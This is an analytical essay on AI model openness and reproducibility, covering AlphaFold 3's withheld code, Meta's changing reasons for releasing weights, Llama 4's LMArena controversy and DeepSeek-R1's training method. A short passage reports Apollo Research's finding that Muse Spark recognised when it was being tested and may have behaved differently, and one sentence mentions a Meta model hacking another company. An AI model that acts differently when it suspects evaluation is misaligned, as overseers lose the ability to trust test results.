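Two of the four reasons hardly applied to AlphaFold 3. Its developers, Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, had no patient scans to protect, and DeepMind had already shown that it could publish usable code. In 2021 it released AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of chemical building blocks, and other groups adapted it for new purposes.

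AlphaFold 3 extended structure prediction to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper, which *Nature* published on 8 May 2024, came with pseudocode and a free web server for non-commercial use. Users could request ten predictions a day, later 20, and had to choose small molecules from a fixed list.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) thought the complaints about the quota were ridiculous, since a dozen students with 20 predictions a day could run 7,000 structures a month. That answers the complaint about numbers, but the fixed list of molecules was a bigger obstacle. However many predictions users ran, they could not test one of the paper's central claims, that the program could handle new drug-like molecules.

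Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, criticised the publication of AlphaFold 3 without its code in an open letter to *Nature*'s editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They predicted that turning the published pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort", and that without full access to the original nobody could be sure a rebuilt version matched it. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but complained that Google had used the standing of a scientific journal while disclosing only as much as would suit "an announcement on a company website".

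The first version of the letter by Wankowicz and colleagues listed 48 endorsers on 11 May. By 16 May there were more than 650, including Benjamin Haibe-Kains, Casey Greene and Anshul Kundaje, who had co-written the mammogram comment. The total passed 1,000 by the end of the month, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN. These counts are approximate because people signed through a web form, and the list contains a few duplicates and at least one username.

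After the first 500 signatures, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they were working on releasing AlphaFold 3, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

The signatories wanted both to check the work and to build on it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that researchers had spent years studying where AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails, and that they could not do the same for AlphaFold 3 without its weights or a rebuilt version. One of his examples needed more than weights, however. His group had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, which others can train. When trained only on alpha helices, one of the two common patterns in which protein chains fold, OpenFold could still predict the rough geometry of the other, beta sheets. Nobody can run that experiment on a finished model, because it has already been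 trained on both.

### How *Nature* applied its rules

*Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) points out that *Nature*'s written policy was for authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Bryce Johnson was a doctoral student in computer science who had also signed the letter. The policy let editors decide whether authors had to release all of their code. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the policy was to make code available "upon reasonable request", with exceptions. She said that when editors make an exception, they work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers can see.

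The letter-writers argued that a separate rule on giving code to reviewers should also have applied. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper and co-wrote the letter, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. Like the paper's readers, he couldn't check the program. He told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and by his account they never showed him the revised manuscript.

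Skipper listed biosecurity, the risk that someone might use biological knowledge to cause harm, among the factors editors consider. Google's scientists hadn't relied on that risk to justify withholding the code. John Jumper, a senior author, reportedly told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and judged that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk. Kohli gave a *Nature* reporter a commercial explanation, saying that the company wanted broad access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

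If safety had been the concern, Johnson argued, *Nature* should have required DeepMind to do what it had done with AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic diseases. DeepMind published that model's code in 2023 but withheld parts of the trained model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson compares this to giving someone a cake recipe instead of a cake. A well-funded laboratory could train its own model and test the method fairly, while casual misuse would be harder. Doing the same for AlphaFold 3 would have revealed far more of the method than the server did, but outsiders could not have checked the published scores directly, because they would have had to train a new model first.

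*Nature* defended itself on different grounds in an editorial on 22 May. The editors wrote that private companies pay for most of the world's research and publish little of it, so it is "important that journals engage with the private sector". The argument has some merit, since the pseudocode taught other scientists a great deal that DeepMind could have kept secret. But DeepMind could have published the same pseudocode in a preprint, a paper posted without peer review, and Johnson thought it should have done that until it was ready to release the rest. AlQuraishi objected that university scientists have to provide their code while a company apparently does not. The editors may also have given up too easily. Within about a week of publication, once enough scientists had complained, DeepMind promised to release the weights, so it might have agreed earlier if publication had depended on it.

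### The release and the rebuilds

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024), just inside its deadline. *Nature* linked to the code on 27 November in *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). This was inference code, which runs the trained model but can't train a new one.

| What outsiders wanted to do | Server, May 2024 | Release, November 2024 |
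|---|---|---|
| Predict many structures | 10 a day, later 20 | As many as their computers allow |
| Try new drug-like molecules | No | Yes |
| Study the weights | No | Yes, if Google approves |
| Retrain the model with other data | No | No |
| Use it in a company | No | No |

Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights set strict terms. Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, government bodies and news organisations, could have the weights, and Google decided each request at its sole discretion. Recipients couldn't share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's predictions to train a similar one. Every file contained an identifier linked to the request, which could help Google trace a leaked copy.

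Meta had also screened applicants for OPT-175B, but it had accepted industry labs. Google excluded all companies, which fits Kohli's commercial explanation better than a concern about biosecurity.

Google DeepMind first released the AlphaFold 3 code under a Creative Commons licence that barred commercial use. It later changed the licence to Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but companies gained little because the terms for the weights stayed the same.

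By then other groups were rebuilding the model from the published description. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 the same month and its successor, Boltz-2, in June 2025, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, produced Protenix. Its developers had to clarify ambiguous passages and correct typographical errors in the description of AlphaFold 3, according to a training course from the European research institute EMBL-EBI. A reviewer with the code might have caught such errors before publication by comparing it with the description.

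AlQuraishi's group and its partners released OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, nearly eighteen months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Anyone can use it, including drug companies (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). The developers want it to become a "bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3 (OpenFold Consortium, *OpenFold3-preview*, project web page). Drug companies helped to pay for such work because they didn't want to depend on Google (Understanding AI, *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*). Members of the OpenFold consortium include Bristol Myers Squibb, Bayer and Roche.

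These rebuilds are good evidence that AlphaFold 3's method works, and in the NeurIPS report's terms they test its robustness, but they don't fully match the original. EMBL-EBI judges Boltz-2 competitive with other rebuilt models but slightly behind AlphaFold 3, especially at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. The published description may have left something out, or Google may have trained its model better. Readers can't tell which from the inference code, because it contains nothing about training.

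The rebuilds also weaken two of the reasons for restricting AlphaFold 3. A web page titled *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven models of this type for download, all under licences that permit commercial use. AlphaFold 3 is absent because Google requires people to request its weights. If the restrictions were mainly for biosecurity, publishing detailed pseudocode defeated the purpose, since others used it to build similar models that anyone can download. The restrictions protected Isomorphic's business for perhaps six months before drug companies had a slightly weaker but unrestricted alternative.

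### Journal practice in 2025 and 2026

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, now has a single code policy for its journals. Under *Our Code Policy*, authors must state whether any new code their paper depends on is available and on what terms, and the publisher strongly encourages them to make it public. *Nature* and its sister journals require authors to submit code for peer review, which is what Dunbrack had asked for. Authors can still keep code from the public where sharing isn't possible. The policy's example is code that would expose participants' private data, but the wording doesn't exclude commercial reasons.

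Submitting code helps only if reviewers look at it. *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026 by the vice president responsible for *Nature*'s research journals, reports that about 25% of reviewers had checked the code. It also describes *Nature Computational Science*, a journal founded in 2021 that insists on seeing code during review and whose editors help authors to publish it. All 205 of its research articles have public code. Authors who can't share their code may submit elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that every journal could do the same, but it does show that a selective journal can insist on code and still attract enough papers.

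Google DeepMind's next prominent biology paper in *Nature*, published in 2026, was much easier to check. It described AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. According to the download page, *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, the company released the weights, the inference code and the training, validation and test data, except for one set of tissue data it had no licence to share. Users must accept non-commercial terms, but the site processes requests immediately. Outsiders can recompute the scores and look for test sequences that leaked into the training data, which they could not do with the mammogram model. To retrain AlphaGenome, they would still have to write their own training program. One paper can't show that *Nature* has become stricter, and Google had less to protect because the data came largely from public research projects.

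In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the group behind AlphaFold. Giving AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little revenue. John Moult, who co-founded the field's main blind test of protein predictions, doubted that the breakup would do much harm, "because other people are now doing it, too".

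## Meta's stated reasons for releasing weights, from LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

While Google was explaining why it withheld its models, Meta's stated reasons for releasing its own kept changing. In 2022 its researchers released OPT-175B to make research on large language models reproducible. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it wrote mostly about people's freedom to run a powerful model at home. Its papers, its announcements and three public letters by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, show how the reasons changed and how much Meta disclosed about its training data over that period.

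### LLaMA and its seven sources

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), presents the release as part of the company's commitment to open science. Meta argued that few researchers had full access to large models, which made it hard for them to find out how the models work or to reduce problems such as bias and toxicity. With smaller models, it said, researchers would need fewer resources to "test new approaches, validate others' work, and explore new use cases". The mention of validating others' work is the closest the announcement comes to the verification argument, but Meta did not offer the weights as a way to check its own claims about LLaMA.

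The terms were much like those for OPT-175B. Meta chose a noncommercial licence, decided on each applicant individually, and again said it wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, making them available to anyone.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight version of the model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, which anyone with the weights could test. They also wrote that leading models can be trained on publicly available data alone. The weights can't settle that claim, so a sceptic would have to collect the same public data and train a model on it.

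The LLaMA paper gave sceptics many of the details they needed to repeat the training. It lists seven data sources and each one's share of the training data, from 67% for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also gives the optimizer, learning rates, batch size and schedule, most of which Google had left out of its mammogram paper. The main obstacle was cost, because training the largest model took 2,048 GPUs about three weeks.

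### RedPajama's rebuild

A group led by the company Together AI tried to rebuild LLaMA's training data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, a published dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens from the same sources, against Meta's 1.4 trillion. Meta had described each source in roughly a paragraph, so the team had to guess at the missing details. The LLaMA paper mentions five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 without identifying them. The team used one snapshot a year from 2019 to 2023, so three of its five are later than any of Meta's. Meta had also trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites, but it gave few details, so the team built its own.

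A rough calculation shows that Meta's GitHub collection was larger than RedPajama's. Touvron and colleagues give each source's share of training and the number of times training went through it, which is enough to work out the source's size. Code from GitHub made up 4.5% of 1.4 trillion tokens, or 63 billion. Training covered only 0.64 of the GitHub collection, so the whole collection held about 98 billion tokens, compared with 59 billion in RedPajama's. The same calculation for Common Crawl gives 853 billion, close to RedPajama's 878 billion. The teams may count tokens differently, but the most likely explanation for the GitHub gap is that they filtered out low-quality code differently. Meta had described its filter in half a sentence, without giving the thresholds.

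The team then trained its own models, and the one with 7 billion weights scored an average of 4.1 points below Meta's across 16 tests. It kept up on tests where a model writes an answer but fell behind on those that compare the probabilities it gives to right and wrong answers. Weber and colleagues suspected both the data and their supercomputer, whose older chips did not support the number format that keeps training stable, so they had to use a lower learning rate. A second run on newer chips might have separated the two causes. If a gap had remained, only Meta's data could have shown where it came from, because LLaMA's weights gave the team a score to compare against but did not help explain the difference.

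Even so, the rebuild is decent evidence that training on public data can get a model most of the way to LLaMA's performance. Other developers later used the data, including Snowflake, Salesforce and the Allen Institute for AI.

Meta's training on Books3, a collection of books still in copyright, also caused legal trouble. The RedPajama team included Books3 at first and then took it down. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued Meta, and their complaint cited the LLaMA paper's list of sources, the same list that had made a rebuild of the dataset possible.

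### What Llama 2, 3 and 4 disclosed

Llama 2 followed the same month, and this time Meta allowed commercial use. In its release section, *Llama 2* (2023) argues that openness would draw on the "collective wisdom, diversity, and ingenuity" of people who work with AI, that collaboration would make the models safer, and that small businesses would save the cost of training their own. The section ends by describing open science as a commitment that Meta intends to keep. Meta had restricted LLaMA in February partly because of the danger of misuse, but by July it was giving safety as a reason to release the model's successor. The leak may have made that change easier, since the restrictions had already failed.

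The Llama 2 paper described the model's training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources that excluded Meta's own products. Weber and colleagues complain that the LLaMA models come with "little to no details about their training data". This is unfair to the first LLaMA, whose data recipe they had managed to follow, but about right for Llama 2.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is far longer. It explains at length how Meta cleaned and filtered web text but, unlike the first paper, doesn't list the sources. It says Meta shared these details to help researchers understand what matters in building such models and to inform public debate. Meta also hoped that releasing the weights would "enable the research community to scrutinize our models" and make them safer. This scientific reason comes second, after the aim of speeding up useful applications.

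In the same passage, Meta says it had a separate team collect the training data and gave that team strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of it. This is a sensible precaution, but researchers with the weights can test whether it worked only indirectly, for instance by checking whether the model completes benchmark questions word for word. A clean result would not prove much, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

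The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, listed its training data as public data, licensed data and material from Meta's own services, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Even a full list of sources would not have let outsiders rebuild the model, because nobody outside Meta holds those conversations. The first LLaMA paper's claim that public data are enough no longer applied to Meta's own models.

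### Zuckerberg's letter of 2024 and LeCun's two arguments

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, alongside the largest Llama 3 model. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that overtook commercial versions of Unix. He argued that developers could adapt an open model, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta wanted independence too, having seen how much control Apple has over what other companies can offer on its phones. He also argued that wide release would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He still cited outside scrutiny, as part of his argument that open models would be safer because many people could examine them.

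Zuckerberg also acknowledged a financial reason. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, a news report from the following year, quotes his explanation that "releasing Llama doesn’t undercut our revenue" as it would for companies with closed models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so there was good reason to expect the policy to last as long as Meta did not sell access to its models.

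Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the public case for openness more often than anyone else at the company. In a dispute with Elon Musk on X in May 2024, he insisted that research is not science unless researchers publish it in enough detail for others to reproduce. This argument is close to Pineau's position, and it concerns papers. When he defended releasing models, he usually argued that people will get most of what they read through AI assistants, so a handful of American companies should not control them. People who speak other languages and hold other values should be able to adapt models of their own. This second argument does not depend on anyone checking a result. It supports publishing weights but has little bearing on whether to publish the data behind them.

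### 2025: the scientists leave

Pineau left Meta in May 2025 and later joined Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. She did not present her departure as a protest. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and created Meta Superintelligence Labs. It closed Papers with Code in July. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, under the structure Meta settled on in August, Wang led TBD Lab, which was responsible for the Llama models, while FAIR, Pineau's old lab, remained a separate team. In October the technology news site The Information reported that FAIR's papers had to pass an extra internal review before publication, which upset some of its researchers, reportedly including LeCun. LeCun left around the end of the year to start his own company.

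The two people who had argued hardest that results should be open to checking had left Meta by the time it decided what to do with its next models. These events don't prove that Meta had turned against open research. The account of the review comes from one outlet, and scientists leave big companies for many reasons.

Zuckerberg's second letter, on what he called personal superintelligence, appeared on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). Safety was again a reason to hold models back, which is defensible because the marginal risk of a release can grow as models become more capable. Meta had already set out risk thresholds for its most capable systems in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, where it also recalled "open sourcing AI research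 and models for over a decade", but Zuckerberg did not say in his letter which models researchers could expect to receive.

### A closed model

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on 8 April, presented the first model from the company's new lab. People could use it in Meta's app, and a few selected customers could try it through an API. Meta gave no reason for withholding the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to open-source later versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised new open models in a post on Threads.

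Meta also claimed that its new training recipe reached Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Outsiders could not test this claim, and the weights alone would hardly have helped them.

The weights would have been much more useful for studying a second finding. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch. It found that the model recognised that it was in a test more often than any other model Apollo had seen. In a follow-up, Meta found early signs that this awareness might change the model's behaviour in a few tests, but judged that this was no reason to delay the launch. Had Meta released the weights that month, other researchers could have looked for the model's internal representation of being in a test, suppressed it, and measured whether the model then behaved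 worse.

Meta was selling access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that releasing weights cost Meta no revenue no longer held for its newest models.

Meta disclosed some information about its training data because the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data, whether or not they release the weights. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) follows an official template that asks for the amount of each kind of data only as a range. Nobody could rebuild a dataset from such a summary, but the requirement did apply to a closed model.

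### The essay of August 2026

In his third letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence is safest when everyone has it, because people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising" in the letter's roughly 6,500 words.

Mark Zuckerberg argues that open source empowers people and prevents centralisation. He also argues that open systems are more secure, because more people find and repair their flaws, and that the United States needs to lead in open models. He does not list checking research results among his reasons. He says AI will speed up science, and his example is scientists reusing open biology models from Biohub, the research organisation he and his wife founded, to make discoveries.

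He comes closest to the old argument when he writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He writes that if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" their personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Users will notice obvious mistakes, such as a wrong flight booking, but they would have difficulty noticing that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Apollo needed purpose-built experiments to find that behavior in Muse Spark.

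Zuckerberg also proposes that leading labs give the government mid-training checkpoints to use and review. Researchers seldom get such checkpoints from large companies and could learn a lot from them, such as when a model acquires a dangerous skill. He does not suggest sharing them with anyone outside government.

Zuckerberg's answer on biological weapons is the weakest part of the case for releasing weights. He doubts that the risk is large and writes that if harmful cases emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with one that people have downloaded. The essay's timing was also awkward. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

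Reviewers mostly discussed Meta's interests. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described a future "that is primarily good for Meta". Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave a commercial explanation, that demand for open weights had returned because running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted control over their models. This seems to explain Meta's return to open weights better than Zuckerberg's views about spreading power do, because he already held much the same views when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

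### Muse Glimmer

Meta released a model, Muse Glimmer, with the essay. It has 30 billion weights and uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes the training data in one sentence: public data, third-party data and information from Meta's products, all curated by contractors and staff. Even with all of this data, nobody outside Meta could have repeated the training, because Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, training the small model on the outputs of a larger one whose weights only Meta had at the time.

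The model card is much more helpful to someone who wants to check the scores. It gives the recommended settings. Glimmer reasons at length before it answers, so if a tester sets the output limit too low, it gives no answer and the test silently marks it wrong. Meta explains how to avoid this. It also reports results where a competitor did better, such as 75.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B against Glimmer's 65.9 on a test of operating a computer. Meta reports that compressing the model to fit a 24-gigabyte graphics card lowers accuracy by about 1% on average over 15 benchmarks, and a student with such a card can check this.

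### Muse Spark Open

The larger release, Muse Spark Open, came on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wants everyone to have access to the best models, including at home. The company mentioned research in only one clause, which describes releasing weights as "part of how safety work advances across the field".

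The announcement does not mention training data or training code. It offers code that makes the finished model run faster, and it points developers to tools for tuning the model further. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that the licence requires anyone who uses the model in a product to display "Built with Muse", companies earning more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta, and all users to accept an acceptable use policy.

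The licence permits internal research, but its conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model. Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether people can safely train other models on text that Muse Spark Open generates. Many academic groups train models on the outputs of open models. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

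Meta gave the open version additional safety training because people would run it without the company's own filters. Lambert believes that it is Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, and that the training lowered its score on a widely used index by about one point. A finding about the downloadable model may therefore not hold for the one that Meta's customers used. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar doubt when they compared OPT-175B with the version of GPT-3 behind OpenAI's API.

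Meta still keeps its strongest models closed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September the company had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta unveiled two closed models that are more capable, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

### Dropped, reduced or replaced

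Set side by side, the documents give these reasons:

| Document | Research | Safety | Developers and business | Spreading power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Main reason | Reason to restrict | – | – |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Closing commitment | Reason to release | Lower costs | – |
| Llama 3 paper, July 2024 | Outside scrutiny | Reason to release | Faster development | – |
| Letter, July 2024 | Scrutiny, for safety's sake | Reason to release | Control over one's own model | Yes |
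| Letter, July 2025 | – | Reason to withhold some models | – | Yes |
| Essay, August 2026 | – | Reason to release | US competitiveness | Main reason |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | One clause | Extra training first | Running and adapting the model | Yes |

Research access was at first Meta's main reason for releasing weights, but it was later reduced to a clause and the argument about power replaced it. Reproducibility in the strict sense, letting others repeat a model's training, disappeared earlier. Zhang and colleagues gave it as an aim for OPT-175B in 2022, but it was not among Meta's later reasons for release. The safety column changes direction so often that it is hard to believe safety decided which models Meta released. A company can reasonably judge that one model is safe to release and another isn't, but between April and August 2026 Meta did not explain either the closing or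 the reopening that way.

Meta could reasonably reply that a biologist or an interpretability researcher can do the same experiments on Muse Glimmer whether Meta released it for science or to hurt its competitors. The volunteers who tested ICML 2026 papers could replace commercial models with open ones only because companies had released the open models, mostly for business reasons. Meta could add that the first LLaMA, its most science-minded release of this period, was available only to people with an approved application, while Glimmer is open to everyone.

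Critics reply that which files a company publishes depends on its motive. A company that wanted others to check its work would start with the evaluation code and the data description, which are small and easy to share, while one that wanted wide use would start with the weights and fast software to run them, which is what Meta offered in October 2026. Meta's best account of its data dates from the release it justified by open science. But the lawsuit over Books3 came soon afterwards and competition grew fiercer each year, so Meta might have become just as secretive about data even if its researchers had kept control. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg was still complaining that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones.

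Meta is right about studying a finished model, but its critics are right about claims that concern the model's training. Meta's motive for releasing weights also affects how long researchers can count on new models. FAIR released more specialised models in 2025, including a 32-billion-weight model for research on code. But someone who built a research programme on Llama in 2024 had to wait sixteen months after Llama 4 for Meta's next downloadable general-purpose language model, Muse Glimmer, and can't know whether Muse Spark 1.3 will ever be available to compare with 1.2.

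## Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo: what outsiders could check

Meta released Llama 4, its last model before a sixteen-month gap in releases, with weights but little information about training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published more about its R1 model three months earlier, including a detailed account of the training method. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the most, including the training data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. Outsiders have tested all three, and their results show what each additional artefact let them find out.

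### Llama 4 and the version Meta did not release

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap d between their scores:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

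Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Companies advertise these scores heavily. When Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025, it announced that its Maverick model had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Willison, *llama 4*). That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard.

Within days, testers reported that the model did noticeably worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even with the instructions Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The results differed because Meta had entered a version on LMArena that was tuned to please human voters, which its announcement called "experimental", and released a different one.

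LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that the entry was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and answers. In these, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, so either the adjustment was incomplete or the two versions differed in more than style. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

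Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that the one it entered on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up. He also denied a rumour that Meta had trained on test questions.

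When he left Meta, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first LLaMA, so his account may be second-hand.

Because the released weights let anyone run the model, people noticed the mismatch within days, and LMArena could test the released version without Meta's cooperation. Customers of a closed model would find the same switch much harder to prove. The weights were not enough to test Al-Dahle's denial, which required searching the training data.

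The testing company Artificial Analysis first marked some multiple-choice answers wrong because Llama 4 had phrased them as "The best answer is A". After it began accepting that wording, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, while Maverick rose from 49 to 50. Two testers with identical weights can therefore get scores seven points apart if they don't share their evaluation code.

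### Private testing on the leaderboard

Three weeks after Llama 4's launch, a group led by researchers at Cohere, which sells competing models, published an audit of LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could enter many versions under false names, compare their results, and publish only the best. In March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten, and no academic lab had any.

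Picking the best of many entries inflates a score even if all the entries are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest probably had the most. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

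How much this matters is disputed. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. They were, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but this doesn't answer the criticism that a company can choose the luckier score. A rough calculation with those margins suggests that someone who entered 27 identical copies and kept the best would gain about 20 points, enough to win 53% of votes against an equal model. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects the effect to vanish as new votes come in.

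Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect for versions that differ from one another, but their numbers are inconsistent. They give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It also argued that a large gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is useful. This is a fair reply when the company releases the version that won. Meta did not, so LMArena's statement that it had always published results only for publicly available models was hard to reconcile with Meta's case.

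Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the retracted scores, which would have shown everyone how well the companies were building models. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private entries. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

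The audit also found that companies with closed models received 61.4% of the voting data, which they can use to tune their models to voters' tastes. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from how the models are labelled, since Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. The audit's conclusions were especially awkward for Meta, which appears only as "one provider" in the abstract that NeurIPS published for *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

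### DeepSeek-R1 and its small reproductions

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download the weights and use them for almost any purpose. DeepSeek published code for running the model but not the training data or the full training code.

In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek claimed that a language model can learn to reason by trial and error, without imitating worked examples written by people. To test this, DeepSeek made a version called R1-Zero by taking DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and giving it questions whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for following the required format.

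Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of the push, A, depends on how an answer did compared with the other 15:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we leave out the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve some of the time, so DeepSeek's choice of questions matters a great deal.

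*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Outsiders could download the model and check the final score, but they had to try the training method themselves to check whether it had produced the improvement.

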